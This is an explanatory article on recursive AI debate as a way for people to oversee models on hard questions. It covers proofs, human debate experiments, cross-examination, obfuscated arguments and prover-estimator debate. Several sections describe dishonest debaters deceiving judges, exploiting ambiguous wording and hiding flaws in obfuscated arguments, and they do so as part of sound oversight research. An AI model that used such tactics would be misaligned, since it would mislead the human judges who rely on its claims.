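# Recursive debate: judging AI claims by splitting them into subclaims

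## How a recursive debate works, and what cross-examination adds

Recursive debate is a family of proposed methods for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI debaters dispute an answer. One defends it with several smaller claims, or subclaims. The other attacks one of these, and the defender must then support that subclaim with still smaller ones. This continues until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge, who is a person or a model standing in for one, to assess. Whichever debater wins the argument over that last claim wins the whole debate.

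Recursive debate and cross-examination address a problem with how AI models are rewarded. Developers train models partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, which works only as long as the raters can tell a good answer from one that just looks good. *Writeup*, a February 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at the AI company OpenAI, compares the situation to hiring a physicist and paying for whatever answers look good to a layperson. The physicist has no reason to be careful, or even right. An AI system that knows more physics than any rater would be in the same position.

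Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed using debate two years earlier, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which debater said the most true and useful things. One debater's gain is the other's loss. The same model can play both sides and improve by playing against itself, as Go programs do. A second model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people need to judge only some of the games. The scheme depends on the assumption that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

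Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. If one debater proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali, the first may object that the passport needed for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second may reply that an expedited one takes two weeks. They don't discuss the beaches, the weather or the air fares. If both debaters argue well, each has already picked the point that decides the question, and the judge can treat the outcome on that point as evidence about everything they left out.

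### Halving a long computation

A disputed computation shows how much recursive debate can reduce the judge's work. Suppose a program runs for 1,048,576 (2^20) steps. Alice claims that it finishes with the output 1, and Bob denies it. The judge has time to check only one step.

Alice begins by stating what the computer's memory contains halfway through, at step 524,288. This splits her claim into two parts, that the program gets from its starting state to this halfway state and that it gets from there to the final state she claims. If her final state is wrong, at least one of these halves must be wrong, and Bob picks one he says is wrong. Alice then states the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. After 10 rounds, 1,024 steps remain in dispute, and after 20 rounds, only one does. The judge carries out that step and compares the result with what Alice said.

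The two halves and the rule that both must be right form a decomposition, which is a set of subclaims plus a rule for using their answers to settle the larger claim. The number of subclaims at each split is the width, here 2, and the number of successive splits is the depth, here 20. The first claim ultimately splits into more than a million of the smallest claims, and the judge looks at one of them.

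Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, write out this protocol for a computation of any length T, where it takes about log₂ T rounds. They prove that it has the two properties a debate protocol needs, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest Alice with a true claim can win whatever Bob does, since she can run the program once and report the true midpoints. Soundness means that an honest Bob can defeat a false claim, since at least one half is always wrong and he can run the program to find out which. The protocol therefore requires that Bob be able to run the program. It also requires memory states short enough to write down, because the judge has to read each one Alice gives, and both requirements cause problems discussed later.

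### What optimal play can decide

Irving and colleagues prove a more general result than the halving trick, replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The theorem covers PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns, and simulating a small physical system for an exponential number of steps. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

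The proof builds up from the judge alone. Call the judge's algorithm H and the question q.

- With no debaters, the judge computes H(q). This covers the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- With one debater, who supplies some evidence x, the answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x) = 1, that is, if there exists an x that satisfies the judge. This gives NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check.
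- With a second debater, who replies with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Alice can win if she has a statement that survives every possible reply.
- Each further turn adds another "there exists" for Alice or another "for all" for Bob.

By a standard theorem of complexity theory, any problem in PSPACE can be written as such an alternating formula, with polynomially many turns. Alice then has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true.

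The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of optimal play. To find the statement that survives every reply, Alice may have to search through exponentially many lines of play, and the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge has limited time but makes no errors. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and ask for richer theories that drop both idealisations. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, notes that debate no longer reaches PSPACE if one gives up optimal play and counts only the problems that a polynomial-time human can verify. The theorem does establish that the judge's weakness need not limit what debate can settle, provided that training can produce strong enough debaters.

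The 2018 debate rules contain little recursion. The debaters make statements in turn and the judge sees them all, but the rules don't require anyone to split a claim or the judge to rule only on the last one. Recursion appears in the examples, such as counting the primes below a large number. Alice gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range, Bob says which half's count is false, and they repeat this on that half until a single number is left for the judge to test. Irving and colleagues treat long simulations in the same way, and say that an argument that looks irreducibly long becomes shallow if the debater states the conclusion of its first half and the opponent picks a half to discuss. They also compare debate with amplification, Christiano's related scheme, in which a person splits a question into subquestions for an AI system to answer. Splitting became a rule of the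 game in the OpenAI team's 2019 work.

The 2018 paper also identifies a limit of halving. If the simulated process involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible, leaving Bob no false step to point to, even though the final result is extremely improbable.

### How little the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem limits the judge's work only to a polynomial amount, which can be large. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the question and transcript together a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. For a question of n bits, this number only needs to grow in proportion to log n. This holds for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the question's length. A judge can therefore decide any problem that debate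 can decide efficiently while reading very little of the question and transcript.

The proof adds one exchange about the judge's own reasoning to the end of an ordinary debate. The judge's procedure can be written as a circuit of m logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits, and then three more bits for the values Alice gave for that gate's output and two inputs. No protocol can get by with many fewer bits, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach at most about 2^k different places. An answer that depends on all n bits of the question therefore requires reading at least log₂ n bits.

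For a million-bit question, the paper's lower bound on what the judge must read is around 20 bits, regardless of how hard the problem is. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit and is 23 bits for a million gates and about 43 for a trillion. These numbers are tiny, but they measure only the judge's effort. The transcript may be enormous, and the debaters again have unlimited power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's effort stays this low when the debaters' power is limited.

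### Rules for human debaters

In the second half of 2019, the OpenAI team tested whether honesty has an advantage when people debate. Experts stood in for the AI systems. One honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one, before a judge who knew less than either. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics and mislead most readers. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team aimed for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read and decide.

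In free-text debates, where statements could be up to 350 characters and there was no other structure, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour were unreliable. The dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or answer with a new question, and the judge lost track of which points were still open. Some dishonest arguments broke the problem down in a misleading way and then filled in the parts with statements that were each true. An honest debater who spent the whole time attacking such a breakdown did worse than one who got to build an argument first.

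The team therefore made the debate symmetrical and wrote the recursion into the rules, which Barnes and colleagues set out as follows:

1. Both debaters, writing at the same time, support their positions with two to four subclaims. Position and subclaims together must fit into 250 characters.
2. Each debater then raises objections to the other's argument, either to a particular subclaim or to the way the subclaims fit together.
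3. The debater under attack concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. The game moves to one challenged objection. A new round begins, with one debater defending the claim and the other the objection, and the depth limit drops by one.
5. When the limit reaches zero, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides whether the claim now in dispute is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. This verdict settles the whole debate.

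The rules do not specify who picks the objection in step 4. To be safe, the team let the dishonest debater pick. It also told judges to assume that one of the two debaters never lies. A judge can then accept whatever both sides agree on and look for evidence of a lie, which is much easier than weighing two long arguments against each other. The assumption may be false during training, but the team argued that this does not matter for optimal play, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, the best strategy is to be honest. It is less clear whether a model would learn this strategy in training, because a judge who favours perfect honesty may give no reward for lying a little less.

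### The prime that counts twice

Once debaters had to defend small claims out of context, the wording of those claims became the weak point. The team illustrates this with a dispute about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, though there are only 8 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The honest debater objects, and the debate moves to a subclaim that there are 5 primes up to 10, though there are only 4.

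To defend the count of 5, the dishonest debater splits the range again, into 3 primes up to 5 and 2 primes "between 5 and 10". Each count is defensible on its own: the primes up to 5 are 2, 3 and 5, and the primes between 5 and 10 are 5 and 7 if "between" includes 5. The sum is wrong because it counts 5 twice, but the honest debater can't safely attack either the second count or the addition. The dishonest debater can defend the second count by saying that "between" includes 5, and defend the addition by saying that it means only numbers above 5, so the ranges don't overlap.

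In the general pattern, the defender relies on a statement X that has two readings. X is true but doesn't support the conclusion on one reading, and supports the conclusion but is false on the other. The defender waits to see which part of the argument is attacked, then picks the reading that suits. With numbers, one clarifying question would resolve this, but it was harder in the physics debates. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending the increase, and the ice with its air when defending the spill. The judge can't simply penalise vague language, because the honest debater is also vague within 250 characters.

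Cross-examination prevents debaters from waiting to see which answer would be most convenient. Instead of making an argument, a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved just after the opponent wrote the statement at issue. The copy has no access to anything that came later, so it can't tailor its answer to later arguments. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The debater can ask several times, say ten, and show the judge the most useful answer. All this happens outside the main debate and takes almost none of the judge's time.

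In the prime example, the honest debater asks the earlier copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. In the team's version, the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 is prime in that range, so the claim of 2 primes is false, and the judge can check this by looking at five numbers. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. If the copy had answered inconsistently, the honest debater could have shown the judge two contradictory quotations.

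### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends what debate can reach in theory. Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins by searching through the moves, using no more memory than the transcript takes up. In the halving game, this limit appears as ambiguity. If the debated computation uses too much memory to write into the transcript, Alice can only describe its halfway state loosely. Some readings of her description fit the first half and others fit the second, so Bob cannot say which half is false, even though he knows that no reading fits both.

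With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice saved at the start of the game for any single bit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, it is as if Alice had written down the entire computation in advance and could no longer change it. Bob can then find the bad step and direct the judge to the few bits that matter. If the copies answer inconsistently, he repeats a question until two answers conflict. This lets debate decide every problem in NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it is larger.

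Later theory also uses "cross-examination" for a simpler procedure. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 version, Alice outputs a record of the whole computation, Bob names one step, and the judge reads only the entries relevant to that step. For the program with 1,048,576 steps, one 20-bit pointer replaces 20 rounds of choosing left or right, and the judge's work no longer grows with the size of the memory. When the debaters are language models, copies are easy to make by running the same model again without the later messages.

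An early experiment hints at how much it helps to make debaters commit to their claims. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the debaters revealed in turn. When the liar had to name a digit at the start, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. When the liar didn't have to name one and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest side won 74.4%. With four pixels the gap was wider, 85.2% against 59.7%. The liar clearly benefited from being able to change its story, though the parallel with cross-examination is loose because the liar here committed to an answer rather than to the meaning of a word.

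### Imitating copies with people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team needed substitutes. The first was backtracking. If a debater gets an unexpected answer, the game returns to the relevant round, the opponent commits to an answer, and play resumes from there. If a debate ends without backtracking, each side could predict the other's answers, which is equivalent to having both sides commit to them in advance. The method relies on good faith, since a losing player could backtrack forever.

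The second substitute, which the researchers had not yet tried, uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate. A debater who suspects that an opponent has changed an answer to suit the moment can challenge it. The opponent's partner then comes in, reads the debate only up to the point that the question concerns, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner sees both answers and guesses which one the opponent's partner gave. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the debate. A reader commenting on the write-up pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose should call for the test at once.

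Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the saved copies were one of the things that had made the mechanism seem much more promising to her. The write-up is more guarded. It gives practical examples in which cross-examination seemed to help, but no measured rate of correct judgments under the new rules. It warns that a dishonest strategy of evasion and partial inconsistency might still succeed. It also warns that the game may have no equilibrium, because a dishonest debater would want to agree with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Training could therefore be unstable. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, includes cross-examination among the alternative protocols in its account of open problems in the theory of debate.

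Establishing exactly what an argument means helps a debater only if they can then find the mistake in it, and an argument may be too large for either debater to find it.

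## Obfuscated arguments: when neither debater can find the flaw

The OpenAI team found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and said they had no fix for it. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument for it is large, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. Bob, the honest debater, can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The rules require him to attack one, and he will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

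The judge can't help an honest debater who is unable to find the flaw, because a debate in which the argument is correct looks nearly the same. Suppose Alice is honest and gives a long, correct argument. Bob lies and says it must contain a mistake, but that he can't find it. Now suppose Alice is lying and her argument is obfuscated. Bob says the same thing, but truthfully. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the first debate and almost always correct in the second. To tell the two apart, the judge would have to check enough steps to rule out even a single flaw, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

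Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might take too much computation for real debaters. Barnes and Christiano found that people could create this situation in ordinary-language debates about physics puzzles.

### A number whose factors nobody can find

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can refute this quickly with the Miller-Rabin test, which can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The test builds on the fact that if an odd number x is prime, dividing 2^(x−1) by x leaves a remainder of 1. For x = 15, dividing 2^14, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5.

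Alice defends her claim by choosing a number X and saying that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that both subclaims seem equally likely to be true. Bob knows that at least one is false, but he can't tell which. If he could reliably tell, he could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges until he found a factor, and nobody knows how to factor numbers of this size efficiently. After 30 rounds of halving, there are about a billion ranges, at most two of which contain a prime factor. Alice has done almost no work, and she doesn't know where the factors are either.

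The example works only if factoring is hard. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, listed RSA-2048 as unfactored on 1 December 2026. The record was an 896-bit number, and the site estimated that factoring RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work. Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. A fast way to factor would invalidate this example, but arguments can be obfuscated without relying on factoring.

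Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would defeat a real debate. Bob could point out that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring. Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof is therefore good evidence that it has none, while his failure to find a factor is only weak evidence about whether her claim is true.

### Four statements, one of them false

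A second example shows how to obfuscate an argument for any false claim F. Alice picks a proposition A that both debaters consider 50% likely to be true. She claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). An "if, then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of Alice's two claims is false. If A is true, the false claim is A ⇒ F, and otherwise it is A.

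Alice next defends each claim with another 50% proposition, B for the first and C for the second:

- 1.1: B ⇒ A
- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The logic is valid because 1.1 and 1.2 together imply A, and 2.1 and 2.2 together imply A ⇒ F. But exactly one of the four statements is false.

| If A is | and | the false statement is |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | 2.1 |
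| true | C is false | 2.2 |
| false | B is true | 1.1 |
| false | B is false | 1.2 |

Each row has a probability of one quarter if the propositions are independent, so Bob finds the false statement one time in four. Alice can keep splitting statements by replacing any statement S with P ⇒ S and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S, where P is a new 50% proposition. If S is true, both replacements are true. If S is false, exactly one of them is false, depending on P. Each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of statements and leaves only one false. Bob's chance of picking it is 1 in 8 after three rounds, 1 in 1,024 after ten and 1 in 1,048,576 after twenty. After twenty rounds, he would need about 727,000 debates to have an even chance of catching Alice once.

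The disputed computation in the previous section also had 1,048,576 smallest claims, but at every split Bob could run the program to see which half was false. Here, each choice depends on a proposition that he can't settle.

### The physics trees

The team used a looser version of the same recipe for the physics puzzles. The dishonest debater starts with the answer it must defend and picks a related subclaim that is likely to be true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim also has to sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that if it is false, assuming it helps to prove the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both points in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many falsehoods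 that the wrong answer follows easily.

Barnes and Christiano published trees of this kind for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could build one for every physics question they had been studying. At the early splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except to look at every subquestion and its answer.

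Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of two honest trees for comparison, and these were large too. One already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The other, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a question small enough to judge. By this time, debaters could give probabilities and were scored on their accuracy. The largest disagreement at the ends of the first tree was between an honest answer of about 100% and a dishonest one of 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. But such small doubts can matter a lot in a long argument. If 30 independent steps must all hold and each is 96% likely, the chance that they all do is only 29%.

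These exercises were exploratory rather than controlled, and Barnes and Christiano don't report how often honest debaters found the flaws or judges reached the right answer. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the errors, the answer was "Not systematically". Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that obfuscation emerged naturally in this work. They conclude that in some settings it is a likely "attractor state", one that debaters tend to end up in. The physics trees are weak evidence for that conclusion. They show that people can build such arguments on purpose, but nobody trained a model on these debates to see whether it would learn to build them.

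### Could the judge learn to spot them?

Obfuscated arguments can be hard to distinguish from honest ones. They are long, and a single error anywhere can invalidate them, but the honest physics trees had the same weakness. They also don't reflect how the debater reached the conclusion, but honest arguments often don't either, because an expert who relied on a trained intuition has to construct a different argument for a judge who lacks it. Even in mathematics, incorrect proofs have sometimes passed as correct for years.

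Another idea is to debate whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. An experienced physicist may feel, from having solved many problems, that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, but can't easily break that feeling into subclaims for a layperson to check. An argument can therefore look suspicious to the expert and still fool the judge.

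Some readers were more hopeful. A commenter on a later post noted that an obfuscated argument has to spread its error thinly over many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may often be recognisably hard, since most lies soon contradict something. A reply suggested that many milder cases, such as "find the best X", would be resolved by giving Bob more computing power and having the judge check whether the answer flipped. Factoring is harder because there is almost nothing between having no factor and having one. Nobody in the exchange could say how common such cases are.

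A third proposal is to have both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge understands, and then quote passages from each other's text. Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this works and said it was close to how they would run debates in practice. But the method only works if the argument is short enough to write down.

### The limit to MA

Barnes and Christiano express this limit in terms of complexity classes. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA (Merlin-Arthur). MA is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have polynomial-length proofs that a randomized polynomial-time checker can test. If the answer is yes, at least one proof convinces the checker with probability above 2/3, and if the answer is no, every attempted proof has a probability below 1/3 of doing so. MA lies inside PSPACE,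 and complexity theorists believe it is much smaller. The earlier results for PSPACE, and for NEXP with cross-examination, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

If Bob has no idea where the flaw is, he can only choose subclaims at random. This exposes a false argument if the argument is small, or if its conclusion could be false only if many of its steps were false. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions don't have arguments of either kind. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident of far more than they could prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

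Iterated amplification, Christiano's scheme for splitting questions into subquestions, has the same problem. It can go wrong without any dishonesty, because a decomposition can include questions the model can't answer. A tree of subquestions that leads to a wrong answer this way may look just like a good one until someone expands all of it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) accept a version of this limit and show how much a judge can do within it. They call their approach doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge have to work efficiently. If a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is.

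The protocol described earlier, in which Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob points to one wrong step, prevents obfuscation. Every step has to be small enough for a person to judge, so Bob can go through them and find the wrong one. In the factoring example, Alice could no longer say that a whole range contains no factors. To rule out every possible divisor up to the square root of RSA-2048, she would have to write out more than 10^308 divisions.

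Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to questions on which people disagree. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out clearly flawed studies. Alice predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in one study. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if their verdicts are close enough to her prediction. In this version, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, although repeating the debate can raise this.

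This extension requires that small errors in the predictions change the final answer only slightly. If they can change it by up to K times their own size, the number of human judgements grows with K². Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no survey, where a few wrong responses barely change the average but a single one can change whether the number of yeses is odd or even. With this condition, the method also covers MA problems whose proofs rely on human judgement.

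The drawback is that the debaters give up recursion and must produce the entire argument in a form a human can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. In a recursive debate, the dispute might narrow to which version of a software library is in use, and the judge could look that up. Without recursion, the model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

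In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) also remove the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. One of their methods lets a single model prove its answer to a judge who spot-checks a few human judgements. This works as long as the answer would stay the same if a small fraction of all the judgements were wrong. Without a condition like this, a single wrong judgement could change the answer, so the judge would have to check all of them.

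### Planting a question with a known answer

In June 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from the doubly-efficient debate team, explored how to bring recursion back. The team worried that a model may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow. In principle, one can translate its reasoning into steps that people can judge, but if t steps became t^100, a ten-step argument would need 10^100 steps.

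Recursion is meant to avoid most of this translation. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. If Bob can pick the one step he disputes, Alice only has to write out 2,000. But she may claim to know the answers to 1,000 questions that neither debater can answer, and get one wrong. Bob can't tell which, so he has to check them all, which again takes a million steps.

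The proposed remedy was to let Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. In the factoring example, he picks two primes, multiplies them and gives the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims that a range contains no factors when the range does contain one, Bob can prove the copy wrong. If the copy admits that it doesn't know, this casts doubt on Alice's claim to know the answer for RSA-2048. Bob's secret knowledge of the answer is called a trapdoor. The method works only if Bob can create such questions and Alice can't tell them apart from real ones.

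For some problems, Bob can't create questions whose answers he already knows. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. If the disputed questions all ask for an input that gives one fixed output, Bob can't plant an answer, because he can't find such an input either. If the output may vary, he can easily plant one by picking an input, computing the output and asking Alice to work backwards.

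The team considered requiring that every type of question come up about as often as its opposite. Bob could then pick a possible answer first and ask whichever version of the question it solves. But this may force the debaters to face questions they can't answer. For example, a computer can quickly determine whether two points in a network are connected by a route of at most a given length. The opposite question, whether they are connected by a longer route that visits no point twice, has no known efficient solution.

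A reader also asked why the fresh copy of Alice couldn't always say "I don't know". The team replied that this would count against her only if Bob's questions were known to be about as hard as the real ones, and that they didn't know how to state this assumption in a useful form. They added that they already had a different protocol with better properties.

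## Prover-estimator debate and its 2026 successor

In June 2025, a year after that post, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published prover-estimator debate, a recursive protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue and earns a reward if Bob's probability for it turns out to be wrong in the direction she predicted. If her argument is obfuscated, she doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't reliably make such predictions.

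Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the main theorem. They joined as authors of the corrected version, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues released in July 2026. This version defines a stable argument differently, so 2025 descriptions of the protocol are partly out of date.

### One round

Before the first round, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

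1. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule turns their answers into an answer for the claim.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the answers, which assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random process draws one combination from Bob's distribution, and the rule turns it into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false). If Alice bet "too low", her reward is the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she bet "too high", it is the reverse, and if she bet "about right", it is zero.
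5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes the one she bets on.

On average, the reward in step 4 measures how far Bob's estimate has moved. If he gave a claim 20% and his distribution over its subclaims implies 60%, a bet of "too low" earns Alice 0.4 on average. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's distribution. As in cross-examination, a separate copy of Alice provides the judge's evidence, but here the copy has seen none of the debate.

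### Betting against a well-calibrated Bob

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true for it to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the original game, Bob had to choose one subclaim to attack, so he would lose nine times out of ten.

Now he can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim is then 90% likely, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. That matches the 0% he gave the main claim, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. He needs the joint distribution for this, because ten independent subclaims at 90% each would all be true 35% of the time.

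Alice can still pick a subclaim and bet that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting that 90% is too high reverses the signs and also gives zero. She could profit only if she knew more about where the error is than Bob's probabilities reflect.

To extend this to every kind of argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. They start with a Bob who treats all combinations of answers as equally likely, and correct him slightly whenever a test that Alice could carry out distinguishes his probabilities from the true answers. He needs only a limited number of corrections, so he doesn't need too much more computing power than Alice. But each correction requires the true answers, so nobody could run this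 procedure. The proof shows that such a Bob exists, and training would have to find him some other way.

Bob must also know what Alice knows. A reader commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

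### Stability

An honest Alice has the opposite problem. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and Bob gives the same answers as before, 0% for the main claim and 90% for each subclaim. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, which is the largest error Alice can point to. If she splits one of those subclaims into ten more, he can spread the error again and be only 1 point off on each.

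The stability ρ limits how far Bob can dilute a lie in this way. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's probabilities for each subclaim lead to an error of at most ρε in the probability he implies for the main claim, so a lower ρ means a more robust argument. An argument that needs all q of its subclaims to hold, and whose subclaims are all true, has ρ = q. A majority vote with two thirds in favour has a ρ of about 4, because overturning it takes errors in about a quarter of the favourable votes.

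The corrected definition uses Bob's marginal (overall) probability for each subclaim, whereas the 2025 version used conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims. In the example, the tenth subclaim has a marginal probability of 90%, but its conditional probability is 0% if the first nine come out true. Under the old definition, Bob therefore made a large error here, although Alice can see only small ones in his overall probabilities. The change makes stability much harder to achieve. The 2025 theorem assumed a ρ of 1/2, so that errors shrink as they pass up to the main claim. With marginal probabilities, ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion could change, because Bob can always put all the necessary errors into the same combination.

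A lie can shrink by a factor of ρ at each split, so the rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. Suppose ρ is 4, there are two rounds of splitting, and Bob gives a true claim a probability of only 20%, an error of 0.8. He can go back to telling the truth in either round, or keep lying until the human judge exposes him.

| Who exposes the lie | Remaining error | Weight | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
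| Bob, in the first round | 0.8 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| Bob, in the second round | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| The judge, at the end | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Bob loses at least 0.05 whichever he chooses. His lie does save him something at the start, where Alice earns 1/64 if an answer drawn using Bob's first probability matches hers. The lie lowers her expected reward by 0.8/64, or 0.0125, which is less than he loses, so he would do better to tell the truth from the beginning.

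### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness result assumes that Alice can split a claim into ρ-stable arguments and answer every subclaim correctly. If she does so honestly, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth, however powerful Bob is. For soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every Alice there is a Bob who limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. Alice therefore does best by answering as many questions correctly as she can.

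Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice defends a false claim with a fragile argument, Bob can give its subclaims suitable probabilities so that she gains almost nothing by betting against him. But he can treat a fragile argument for a true claim similarly, which may leave an honest Alice with too little reward to learn from. Instability can therefore make the method less useful, but not less safe. Developers could also tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked.

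Together, the two results show how often Alice answers correctly when both debaters play well. In a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader, she commits to the strategy that does best given that Bob will choose his best response to it. If suitable arguments exist for all but a small fraction ε of questions, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of all questions correctly in every such equilibrium, or more than 95% when ε is 1%. The loss of 5ε allows for questions without suitable arguments, errors in Bob's probabilities, and both players falling slightly short of their best strategies.

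The theorem requires Alice to commit first because it constructs Bob by repeatedly consulting a fixed Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice. The guarantee also holds only on average over a set of questions, so Alice may still benefit from lying on a particular one.

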